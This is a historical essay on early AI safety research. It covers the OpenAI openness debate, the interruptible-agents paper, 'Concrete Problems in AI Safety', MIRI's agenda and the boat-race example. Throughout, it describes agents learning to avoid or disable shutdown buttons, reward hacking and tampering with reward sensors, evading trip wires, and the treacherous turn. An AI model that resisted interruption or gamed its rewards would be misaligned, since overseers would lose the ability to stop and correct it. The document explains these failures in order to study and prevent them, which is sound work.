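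Suppose Dr Good is a year ahead of her rival and needs six months for safety work. If she keeps her designs secret, she finishes six months before him. If she publishes them and her rival needs only a month to build the machine, he finishes five months before her. Openness removes the lead that would have given her time for testing, so the most careless person with the designs determines how soon the machine is built.

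Alexander accepted that openness would be a good defence against concentrated power if AI improved slowly and people could control it easily. He thought it more likely that AI would go from below human ability to far above it very quickly. The case for openness therefore depends largely on how fast an intelligence explosion would be, and also on the cost of computing. The most capable systems now need so much computing to train that a Dr Amoral with little money could not copy them from a published method. But publishing a finished model removes much of that protection, because running a model costs far less than training it.

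Nick Bostrom examined the question more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, written in 2016 at the centre that Musk's grant had helped fund. He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term. In the long term, he thought sharing safety techniques and goals would probably still help, but sharing code and science could narrow the gap between competitors. The leader might then be unable to use any safety measure that caused a delay or made its AI perform worse.

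Bostrom also separated the problem of controlling an AI from the political problem of ensuring that people use it for everyone's benefit. Spreading the technology helps with the political problem by making it harder for a small group to monopolise it, but it also tightens the race to develop AI, which makes the control problem worse. OpenAI's founders had mostly argued about the political problem. Bostrom's paper does not show that they were wrong, because someone who thinks tyranny is much more likely than loss of control could reasonably accept a tighter race.

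Demis Hassabis raised the same objection privately. On 2 January 2016 he emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket, then told him that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might be "actually very dangerous", and linked to Alexander's essay. Hassabis had an interest in discouraging OpenAI, which was trying to hire the people he wanted, but that does not weaken the argument.

Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He fairly summarised Alexander's worry that if AI improved suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to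 not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever's plan partly answers Alexander's objection, since secrecy near the end would stop Dr Amoral from copying the last steps. However, OpenAI would have to recognise in time that AGI was close, and it could not take back what it had already published. The plan also undermines the founders' case for distribution, because a laboratory that keeps its science secret as it approaches AGI is the kind of single, powerful developer they feared. Everyone else would have to trust it to share the benefits, much as DeepMind's founders had to trust Google.

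The founders were less clear in public. OpenAI told the tax authorities later in 2016 that regularly sharing its research was "central to the mission", and that it intended to make that research freely available. Brockman did concede in a draft answer to *Wired* that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. But someone who joined in 2016 because of the name could easily have missed that OpenAI's leaders already expected to publish less.

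### The laboratory in 2016

OpenAI's tax return for 2016 lists 52 employees and about $13 million in revenue, nearly twice what the Future of Life Institute had awarded to its 37 grant winners combined. Brockman later said OpenAI had about 40 staff at the beginning of 2017; the return may include people who worked there for only part of the year. Musk paid the rent on the Pioneer Building in San Francisco, which was about $142,000 a month at first. Since he was personally responsible for the lease, he had Altman's name removed from it and planned to house his brain-implant company, Neuralink, there as well.

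Hiring was the founders' main concern. New researchers were offered a salary of $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000, which they could take as shares in Y Combinator or SpaceX. Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding team about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI had been founded partly out of fear of DeepMind, and when Brockman asked in February whether to raise the offers, Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

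In its tax application, OpenAI listed three technical goals: an agent that could solve a wide variety of games, a robot that could do housework, and a system that could follow complicated instructions in ordinary language. The third goal describes what ChatGPT would do six years later. OpenAI also told the tax authorities it did not plan to help develop commercial products. Its achievements that year included a few research papers and OpenAI Gym, a set of software environments in which anyone could train and compare reinforcement learning agents.

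The tax return also lists "building a safety team" among the year's achievements but does not give the team's size or budget. Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on the 2015 grants, joined from Google in mid-2016 and became the team's best-known member. OpenAI's John Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared that June, and in December OpenAI described a boat-racing program that had found an unintended way to score. None of OpenAI's three technical goals was about safety, but it had people working on the problem within a year.

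The founders were optimistic about that work. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into the control problem, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also believed OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, which would have been by early 2021, but nobody has solved it yet.

### From the control dispute to the verdict

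In 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, but Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman told him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". While they argued, Musk stopped his quarterly payments and Hoffman covered the salaries. Musk left in February 2018, and OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the non-profit in March 2019. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said that this arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and that the non-profit would stay in control. Under the terms it agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that October, the company must have the same mission as the non-profit. The restructuring also left a safety committee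 of the non-profit's board with the power to halt a release, which is close to the second key Altman had proposed ten years earlier. Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had funded. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict. The jurors ruled only on the three-year time limit, not on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (Fortune, 2026). The cut-off for the first of his claims was 5 August 2021, according to The American Bazaar. Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

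## DeepMind's first safety group and the paper on interruptible agents

Shane Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that DeepMind hired its first person to work on AI safety "back in 2013 or so", about two years before OpenAI opened. He had already published on the subject but would work on it only part-time, because he feared that dropping his other AI research would hurt his career. Legg had described this cultural obstacle in 2011, and DeepMind ran into it even though its founders worried about AGI.

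It is unclear when DeepMind's safety group formed. Legg told Patel that DeepMind "always had an AGI safety group", and TIME reported in 2023 that he had led the company's technical safety team since its founding in 2010. But if the group's first hire came in 2013, it can hardly have been more than Legg and a few interested colleagues until then. Business Insider, which reported on the group's new recruits in 2016, could not establish when it had formed. Legg stayed in charge of AGI safety, and *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) says that he leads an internal AGI Safety Council that recommends safety measures.

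The 2016 recruits were Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega. Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had just finished her doctorate. Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and applied ideas from information theory and statistical physics to decision-making. Leike came from FHI, which had hired him that year, and he remained an associate there. Like Legg, he had written his thesis under Marcus Hutter. Safety was still a very small part of what DeepMind did, since the company had around 400 people, according to *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, NZEDGE's reprint of a January 2017 profile.

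The group worked closely with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). According to FHI's review of 2016, researchers from the two organisations met every week that year and held a monthly seminar on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London. At the second seminar, which FHI hosted, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind gave an overview of his work on models of agents, and Owain Evans of FHI led a discussion of Stuart Russell's cooperative game between a person and a robot. The seminars were still running in early 2017. They built on joint papers already under way. Orseau wrote the best known of these with Stuart Armstrong of FHI, who was also a research associate at MIRI. MIRI announced the paper on 1 June (MIRI 2016), and Orseau and Armstrong presented it later that month at a machine learning conference in New York.

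### A robot that learns to stay indoors

People who train a robot sometimes have to stop it. A reinforcement learning agent may learn to avoid whatever leads to a stop, or to disable its stop button, because being stopped reduces its reward. It could also learn to provoke interruptions if they increased its reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers chose the right reward function, so that any problems come only from the interruptions.

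In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1. The owner cares more about the boxes outside, which is why they earn more. But it rains half the time, and when it rains somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. If a trip out and back counts as one job, the robot can expect:

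- 0.6 for sorting a box
- 1 for a trip outside, if nobody ever interrupts
- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for a trip outside, if somebody stops the robot whenever it rains

With these rewards, the robot learns to stay inside and sort once rain spoils more than 40 per cent of its trips. The owner only wanted to keep it dry, but has accidentally taught it to neglect the more important job. Staying indoors does little harm, but the robot would earn more by blocking the shutdown signal and finishing its trips in the rain, since every trip would then earn 1.

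Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data would work in this case, but not in general. Suppose a shortcut succeeds half the time and the operator steps in whenever it is about to fail. If those runs are deleted, the shortcut never fails in the remaining data, and the robot will use it more. Armstrong warned of this problem in the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016). He had earlier proposed compensating an agent for an interruption with extra reward, which here would mean giving the robot a reward of 1 for a rainy trip, as if it had delivered the box. The 2016 paper on interruptible agents needs no such compensation and handles repeated interruptions.

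### Making the interruption part of the agent

Orseau and Armstrong stop treating an interruption as an event in the outside world. They make it a temporary, forced change in the agent's own behaviour, so that to the learning algorithm it looks as if the agent had decided to come indoors. They define an interruption scheme by three things:

- I is the initiation function. It takes the history so far, h, and gives a number between 0 and 1. It might be 1 when an operator presses a remote control or the robot reaches the edge of a cliff, and 0 the rest of the time.
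- θ, the Greek letter theta, is a cap between 0 and 1 that rises towards 1 over time. The probability that an interruption starts at step t is θₜ × I(h).
- π^INT is the interruption policy, meaning what the agent does during an interruption. It might stop all movement, or step back from the cliff.

If π is the agent's base policy, which it follows when nobody interferes, then its probability of taking action a is:

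INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) × π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) × π(a | h)

If somebody presses the button (I = 1) when θ is 0.9, the robot follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and continues with its own plan with probability 0.1.

Orseau and Armstrong point out that θ is the chance that the agent obeys after somebody has pressed the button, not the chance that somebody presses it. Early in training, the button is designed to fail some of the time because the agent has to explore. If it rained every day and the button always worked, the robot would never carry a box in and could never discover that doing so is worth 1.

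The paper gives two schedules that raise θ slowly enough. One is 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in its present state and c′ is a constant no greater than 1. With c′ at 1, the button works 90 per cent of the time on the hundredth visit and 99 per cent on the ten-thousandth. The other schedule is 1 − c′/log t, where t counts all the steps so far. With the same constant, the button works about 93 per cent of the time after a million steps and 95 per cent after a billion. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable from the start but slows exploration. Under either schedule, the button would be a poor emergency stop for a robot that works near people.

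The difficulty disappears once an agent has finished learning. Orseau and Armstrong show that an already optimal policy passes their test for any value of θ, so designers can train the agent first and then add a button that always works. The schedules matter for an agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it.

### What "safely interruptible" means

The definition compares two policies. Take an agent that has been learning for a long time under interruptions, and suppose that from now on nobody interrupts it again. Let V*ₜ be the reward that the best possible policy would collect from this point onwards, and Vₜ the reward that the agent's base policy would collect from the same point. The base policy is safely interruptible if the gap between them shrinks to nothing:

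V*ₜ − Vₜ → 0 as t → ∞

This must hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, with some sequence of θ that rises to 1 in each case. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time approach zero, so an agent can satisfy it and still perform badly at times, provided those times become rare.

The agent must therefore learn to act as if it will never be interrupted again. The Future of Humanity Institute explained why this is desirable with the example of a Mars rover. Engineers who train the rover on Earth will shut it down and return it to the start whenever it strays out of bounds. Nobody can do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to rely on it.

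"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. The definition doesn't mention harm, and an agent with a terrible reward function could satisfy it perfectly by learning to pursue that reward as well as possible. This isn't a mistake in the mathematics, because Orseau and Armstrong had set the problem of bad rewards aside, but it means that an agent that is "safe" in this sense could still cause harm.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

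Orseau and Armstrong apply the definition to two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action. Both usually choose the action with the highest entry, with an occasional random choice in order to explore. They differ in how they update the table. Q-learning uses this rule:

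Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is the state it has reached. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in the new state, so Q-learning updates the entry as if the agent will take the best action next, whatever it actually does.

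Sarsa's rule has no maximum:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Researchers call Sarsa "on-policy" because it learns the value of the behaviour it is following, and Q-learning "off-policy" because it can learn the value of the best behaviour while following another.

The warehouse robot shows why this matters. Once outside, it can carry in a box, which is worth 1, or come in empty-handed, which is worth 0. When it rains, the interruption forces it to come in empty-handed. Suppose the robot already knows those two values, its estimate for going outside is 0.6, and α is 0.1. To keep the sums short, γ is 1 and each job ends when the robot is back indoors. (The starting estimate and α are illustrative.)

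| Algorithm | Estimate after a dry trip | Estimate after a rainy trip | Long-run estimate | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.5 | Stay in and sort |
| Safe Sarsa | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 | Go outside |

After a dry trip, every estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. After a rainy trip, Q-learning still uses the best action available outside, so the forced retreat makes no difference. Sarsa uses the retreat and gets 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54. Its estimate for going outside eventually settles around 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting.

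To prove that Sarsa fails, Orseau and Armstrong use an even simpler world with two states. The agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 at every step, or move to the second and earn 1 at every step. In the second state, an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, so without interruptions moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying is worth 1.8. Once θ reaches a half, interruptions bring the value of moving below 1.75, and an agent that takes them into account stays in the first state. It remains 0.2 short of the best policy however long it learns.

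Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa, which they call Safe Sarsa. The algorithm draws a′ in the update from the base policy, so it is the action the agent would have chosen without interference rather than the one it actually takes. The robot still comes in out of the rain, but it doesn't learn from doing so.

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require a finite number of states, a way to get from any state to any other, and endless exploration. θ must rise slowly so that exploration never ends. On its nth visit to a state, the agent explores at random with probability c/√n, and even if somebody presses the button, it escapes interruption with probability c′/√n. If it has m actions to choose from, the chance that it tries any particular one is at least c × c′/(m × n). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which guarantees that the agent will try each action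 infinitely often. If θ rose much faster, the corresponding sum could be finite, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether some other method would allow θ to rise faster.

Q-learning is safely interruptible only if it registers the interruption as a change in its own action. In the original story, however, a person carries the robot indoors. If this happens after the robot has chosen to pick up a box but before it can do so, Q-learning records that picking up boxes often earns nothing, and it learns to stay inside, as Sarsa does. To avoid this, the owner would have to build a robot that walks indoors on command.

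### An agent that can learn any computable world

A warehouse with a handful of states is a long way from superintelligence. Orseau and Armstrong therefore asked whether a much more capable agent could pass. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, was not a good candidate, because Orseau had proved in 2013 that without extra exploration it does not always approach optimal behaviour. They chose an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter had defined in 2011. It has a numbered list of every environment that a computer could simulate and in which chance plays no part. Instead of updating a table, it follows this rule:

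1. Cross out every environment that conflicts with what has happened so far.
2. Follow the best policy for the first environment still on the list.
3. Occasionally, at random moments, take random actions for about log t steps, then go back to the first step.

The true environment is on the list and the agent never crosses it out, so the agent must eventually settle on one environment. The random actions expose any false environment that would keep it behaving badly. Orseau and Armstrong made the bursts of random actions more frequent, starting them with a probability of roughly 1/√t instead of 1/t. With the original rate, θ would have to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t), and the button would work only about 62 per cent of the time after a million steps. With the new rate, it works about 93 per cent of the time. They proved that the modified agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense.

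No real computer could run this agent, but Orseau and Armstrong offered it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. They trace this worry to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. The agent is a fair counterexample to the claim that great ability is enough to produce resistance. But Bostrom's argument is about an agent that compares a future in which it keeps running with one in which it doesn't. The agent in the proof never makes that comparison, because it plans as though nobody will interrupt it. The proof doesn't show whether engineers can make a practical system plan this way, or keep it doing so as it learns more about itself.

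An agent that expects no interruptions has no reason to disable its off switch, but it also has no reason to protect it. If the cable to the button lay between the robot and the boxes, the robot might cut it to save time.

### What the proofs leave out

All the results concern the long run and do not establish how many steps an agent needs before its behaviour is nearly right, and a robot could do a lot of damage in the meantime. They also depend on simplifying assumptions that do not hold for practical systems, including the neural networks that every leading AI system uses. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike explained that convergence proofs work nicely when an agent can keep a table of states, but "all bets are off" when it has to estimate values with a formula or a neural network.

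Orseau and Armstrong were also unsure about policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly instead of choosing from a table of values. When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, they mostly use methods of this kind, so these methods now matter more than the algorithm that most easily qualifies as safely interruptible.

The theory covers what an agent learns from being interrupted, but little of it applies to an agent that plans around its overseers. A language model's training data includes descriptions of off switches, so the model can infer that shutdown would end its task without ever having been shut down. The theorem therefore does not rule out Bostrom's treacherous turn. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, called the paper groundbreaking but considered its subject only one part of making an agent corrigible.

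Sometimes an agent should plan for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is switched off at two o'clock every night. It should finish what it is doing or leave things tidy beforehand, but an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to prepare. They thought this might need a completely different solution. The Future of Humanity Institute reported in autumn 2016 that the two were working on a sequel about agents that cannot explore fully because of interruptions, and cases where people want to penalise misbehaviour. *Safely Interruptible Agents* covers only single agents, and *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together.

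The mathematics also does not help to decide who should be able to stop a machine, or when. Orseau and Armstrong take the initiation function as given and note only that the designers should specify it, so that not just anyone can interrupt the agent. That is good enough for a warehouse, but who can interrupt an AGI is a question of power, of the kind that DeepMind's safety board was supposed to oversee.

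### The "big red button"

FHI counted more than a hundred media articles that mentioned the paper, and Hassabis and Legg both pinned tweets about it. A newsletter republished by the Future of Life Institute (2016) called the coverage "often hyperbolic" and listed Newsweek and BBC News among the outlets. Seven months later the profile that NZEDGE reprinted still described the work as developing a "big red button" to turn off machines that misbehave.

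The phrase came from Orseau and Armstrong's own abstract, but journalists mistakenly focused on the off switch, which is easy to build and which the paper assumes already exists. Orseau and Armstrong proved that certain agents, even after many interruptions, will eventually learn the job they would have learned without any. The theorem would hold equally for a button that made the robot turn left instead of switching it off. It does not provide a way to stop a machine that already has the ability and a reason to resist.

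DeepMind's safety researchers soon turned from proofs to experiments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents eight safety tests for learning agents. In one, set on a small grid, the direct route to the agent's goal crosses a square that halts it half the time, while a detour over a button turns the halting off. The detour earns more reward, but a hidden score counts only the runs without an interruption, and the direct route does better on that score. Neither of the two standard learning agents they tried did well on the full set of tests. Meyer (2017) covered the gridworlds for Fortune under a headline that asked whether AI could "Break Free and Kill Us All".

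*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's current plan, which is to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them and to train models that do not knowingly act against their developers' intentions. In case that training fails, DeepMind would treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and using other AI systems to monitor it. The paper leaves for future work the new risks that superintelligence might bring.

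## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, June 2016

Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptible agents assumed that the designers had chosen the right reward function. Three weeks later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways a machine learning system could cause an accident, two of which begin with a wrong reward function. It defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its main example was a robot that cleans an office.

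"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed safety without relying on superintelligence, on the grounds that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". The paper expected ordinary accidents to become more serious as AI systems took on more complicated tasks with less supervision. A speech recogniser that mishears a word does little damage, but a program that runs a factory may do harm that people cannot easily correct.

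### How the authors were connected

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. Google Brain encouraged the project and its publication, even though OpenAI's founders had wanted somebody other than Google to develop AGI first.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew partly on online posts about AI safety by two of its authors, Steinhardt and Christiano, who had both attended the Puerto Rico conference. Amodei, another author, had helped review proposals for the Future of Life Institute's grant competition. A grant from that competition supported Christiano's work on the paper. Christiano also did a little of that work as a contractor at OpenAI, and Amodei moved there the same summer. Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI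 commented on the text in detail, while their labs were competing for staff.

### Side effects

Suppose a robot earns reward only for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands in its way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and the reward function gives the vase no value. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot might damage.

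One remedy is to penalize the robot for any change to its surroundings. The simplest version measures how much the room differs from its starting state. Amodei and colleagues called this "very naive", because the robot would then try to stop other people from changing the room too. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still.

In an illustrative example, a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box, loses 1 for every second it works, and loses 3 for each object that changes. The direct route takes four seconds and breaks a vase, while a detour takes six. A colleague is about to open a window, and the robot could spend one more second to keep it shut.

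| Plan | Reward before penalty | Score if compared with the start | Score if compared with standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 6 | 6 − 9 = −3 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 − 6 = −2 | **4 − 3 = 1** |
| Detour, and keep the window shut | 3 | **3 − 3 = 0** | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 |

The robot does best under the simple penalty by keeping the window shut, while the better penalty leads it to take the detour and leave the colleague alone. The size of the penalty also matters. If the penalty for each change is less than 2, the robot breaks the vase, and if it is more than 4, the robot leaves the box where it is. A designer would have to find the right range without knowing what the robot will encounter.

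Standing still is also a poor standard of harmlessness for a robot halfway through carrying something heavy. The penalty depends on how the designers describe the room, since a spinning fan could count as a constant state or as a continual change.

Another idea was to penalise the robot for being able to affect its surroundings, even if it never does. An existing measure of this ability, called empowerment, is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's possible actions could carry about its future surroundings. But a button that cuts power to a million homes adds at most one bit, because the robot can only press it or not. The robot would get the highest possible score if someone merely wrote down everything it did. A robot with this penalty might even smash a vase to remove its option of breaking it later.

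Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment in which an agent has to move a block past many vases in a simulated room. The vases would be in new places each time, so the agent could not memorise a safe route. The experiment would test whether the agent learned to avoid them without being told to. If it did, researchers could move on to real rooms and then check whether the same penalty works for a completely different task.

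### Reward hacking

A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, one rewarded for cleaning up messes can make more of them, and one judged by how much bleach it uses can pour the bleach down the drain. This kind of reward hacking had already happened in real systems. An evolutionary program meant to design a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

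Amodei and colleagues thought such failures had general causes beyond carelessness. The robot sees only part of the office, so its designers end up rewarding what it sees. Using more bleach may correlate with cleaner floors in ordinary conditions, but the correlation disappears once the robot tries to use as much bleach as possible. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Some physical device also has to calculate the reward, and a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with it.

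An ordinary reward function is fixed, so it cannot adapt when the agent finds a way to game it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that designers could train a second system to work against the agent by looking for situations that the agent rates highly but a person would rate badly. The second system would have to be more capable than the agent, at least at this task, so it becomes harder to build as the agent improves.

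"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests extending an earlier experiment called the delusion box, in which an agent can distort its own perception so that it appears to earn a high reward. Amodei and colleagues wanted simulated worlds where such distortion could arise naturally, for example because the agent can bend the light near its camera. Researchers could then look for training methods that produce agents that still pursue the real goal.

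### Oversight that costs too much

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone for its owner. Somebody who spent hours inspecting the office could judge the robot's work best, but nobody can do that after every training run. The designers therefore rely on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that learns from these may throw away the phone or sweep dirt under the rug.

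The main remedy was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent is scored on everything it does but sees its score only occasionally, so it has to learn what predicts the score. After a few thorough inspections, the robot might discover that asking "is the room clean?" usually gives the same answer as an inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt is nearly as good. Hiding dirt under the rug would make these easier checks less accurate, so the robot would have a reason not to do it. In the most promising version, the agent chooses when to ask for its real score.

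Scalable oversight was the easiest of the five problems to test. Researchers could train an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, show it the reward for only a random 10 per cent of its attempts, and see whether it learned almost as fast as usual. Then they could try Atari games, where an agent might work out the scoring of *Space Invaders* by asking about a few moments when an enemy ship blew up. Within a year, Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind had trained agents on Atari games using people's judgements of short video clips.

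### Safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error can try something disastrous. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Suppose the robot chooses an action at random once every 100 steps, and putting the mop in the socket is one of its 50 possible actions. At one step a second, it will do this about every 83 minutes on average.

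Engineers often deal with this by programming a rule for each danger. A robot helicopter, for example, can automatically climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when there are only a few dangers and the engineers know them all, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

Amodei and colleagues described a more general method that needs a trusted policy, a way of acting that engineers already know to be safe, and a model that predicts the result of each action. Before the agent tries something new, it checks whether the trusted policy could recover from the predicted result. For example, a helicopter may dive as long as it can still pull out in time. The check depends on the model's accuracy, though, and agents explore partly because their models are incomplete.

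"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a set of simulated worlds containing very different kinds of trap, with enough of a pattern that a clever agent could predict them. The goal was to find a single agent design that could avoid them all. The gridworlds that Leike and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2017 cover four of the paper's five problems, all except scalable oversight. As expected, standard agents failed on side effects and reward hacking, because nothing in their algorithms dealt with either.

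### Changed conditions

A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office. If it has never seen a pet, it might wash one with soap. Such mistakes are especially dangerous when the system is confident. Some of the paper's authors had trained speech recognisers on clear recordings and found that the recognisers did badly on noisy ones but were often highly confident.

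One remedy corrects for the change by giving some training examples more weight. As an illustration, suppose that 10 per cent of the rooms in the robot's training had carpets, but half the rooms in the new building do. The robot cleans 60 per cent of carpeted rooms properly and 90 per cent of the others, so its success rate in training was 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 90 = 87 per cent. To predict its success rate in the new building, the designers count each carpeted room from training 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 times and each of the others 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 times, which gives 75 per cent.

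This method assumes that the right way to clean a given kind of room is the same in both buildings. If the new carpets are antiques, the estimate is wrong, and the designers cannot discover this from unlabelled pictures of the rooms. The method also fails if the robot never saw a carpet in training, since there are no examples of carpeted rooms to count more heavily.

Amodei and colleagues suggested an experiment that would train a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings and test it on noisy and accented speech. Its confidence should be accurate even if it cannot transcribe everything correctly. When it assigns a word 80 per cent confidence, for example, it should be right about 80 per cent of the time. A system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can request help or act cautiously.

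### MIRI's technical agenda of 2014

MIRI had published its own list of problems in December 2014, in a technical agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the agenda is about reliability, including how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

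Logical uncertainty, another of the topics, shows how different MIRI's approach was. Ordinary probability theory deals with facts that an agent has not observed, such as how a coin will land. It assumes that the agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. On that assumption, an agent that knows the definition of pi should be certain of its trillionth digit. A sensible person who had not calculated it would give each possible digit a one in ten chance, and MIRI wanted a theory of when such guesses are reasonable. A real agent constantly needs to make guesses like these, for example when it predicts what a program will do without running it.

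MIRI looked first for a solution that would work with unlimited computing power, and left efficiency for later. If nobody can describe a safe program even for an infinitely fast computer, then something more basic than engineering is missing. Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as a precedent. Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a machine could in principle play perfectly, 47 years before Deep Blue beat the world champion.

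The agenda assumes an agent that is much more capable than people and may be able to redesign itself. That is why it emphasizes proof. If the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again, as Bostrom had argued, designers cannot rely on trial and error and need to understand the system before they switch it on. The robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is much less capable, so its designers can watch it fail and try again.

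Amodei and colleagues credited MIRI with studying several of the issues in their own paper, such as agents that tamper with their rewards. But they thought MIRI's work was "at a more philosophical level" and had not focused much on modern machine learning. By the standards of MIRI's agenda, the paper's focus on modern machine learning is a weakness, because a remedy that works on a cleaning robot may fail on an agent that understands the remedy. Amodei and colleagues noticed this problem in at least one case. They suggested leaving deliberate loopholes in an agent's environment as trip wires, to reveal whether it would cheat, but warned that a capable agent might recognise the trip wires and cheat elsewhere. They mentioned shutdown only briefly, although it was a central concern for MIRI.

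"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suited machine learning researchers much better than MIRI's problems did. They already knew the paper's vocabulary and could start with software they had. Most of its problems had an existing literature, and a solution would often be useful apart from safety. For example, an agent that learns from a tenth of the usual feedback is cheaper to train. A doctoral student could publish the results without persuading a supervisor that superintelligence was coming. MIRI's problems required mathematical logic, which few of these researchers had studied, and no experiment could show whether an answer was right.

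Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone the day after it appeared, but she had commented on the draft and was not a neutral reader. That summer, MIRI added a second research agenda, on advanced machine learning systems, while continuing its first. The new agenda covered similar problems, including how to measure side effects and how to oversee a system that knows more than its overseer.

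### The boat race

In December 2016 Jack Clark and Amodei published the field's best-known example of reward hacking in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. OpenAI had been training an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

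The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

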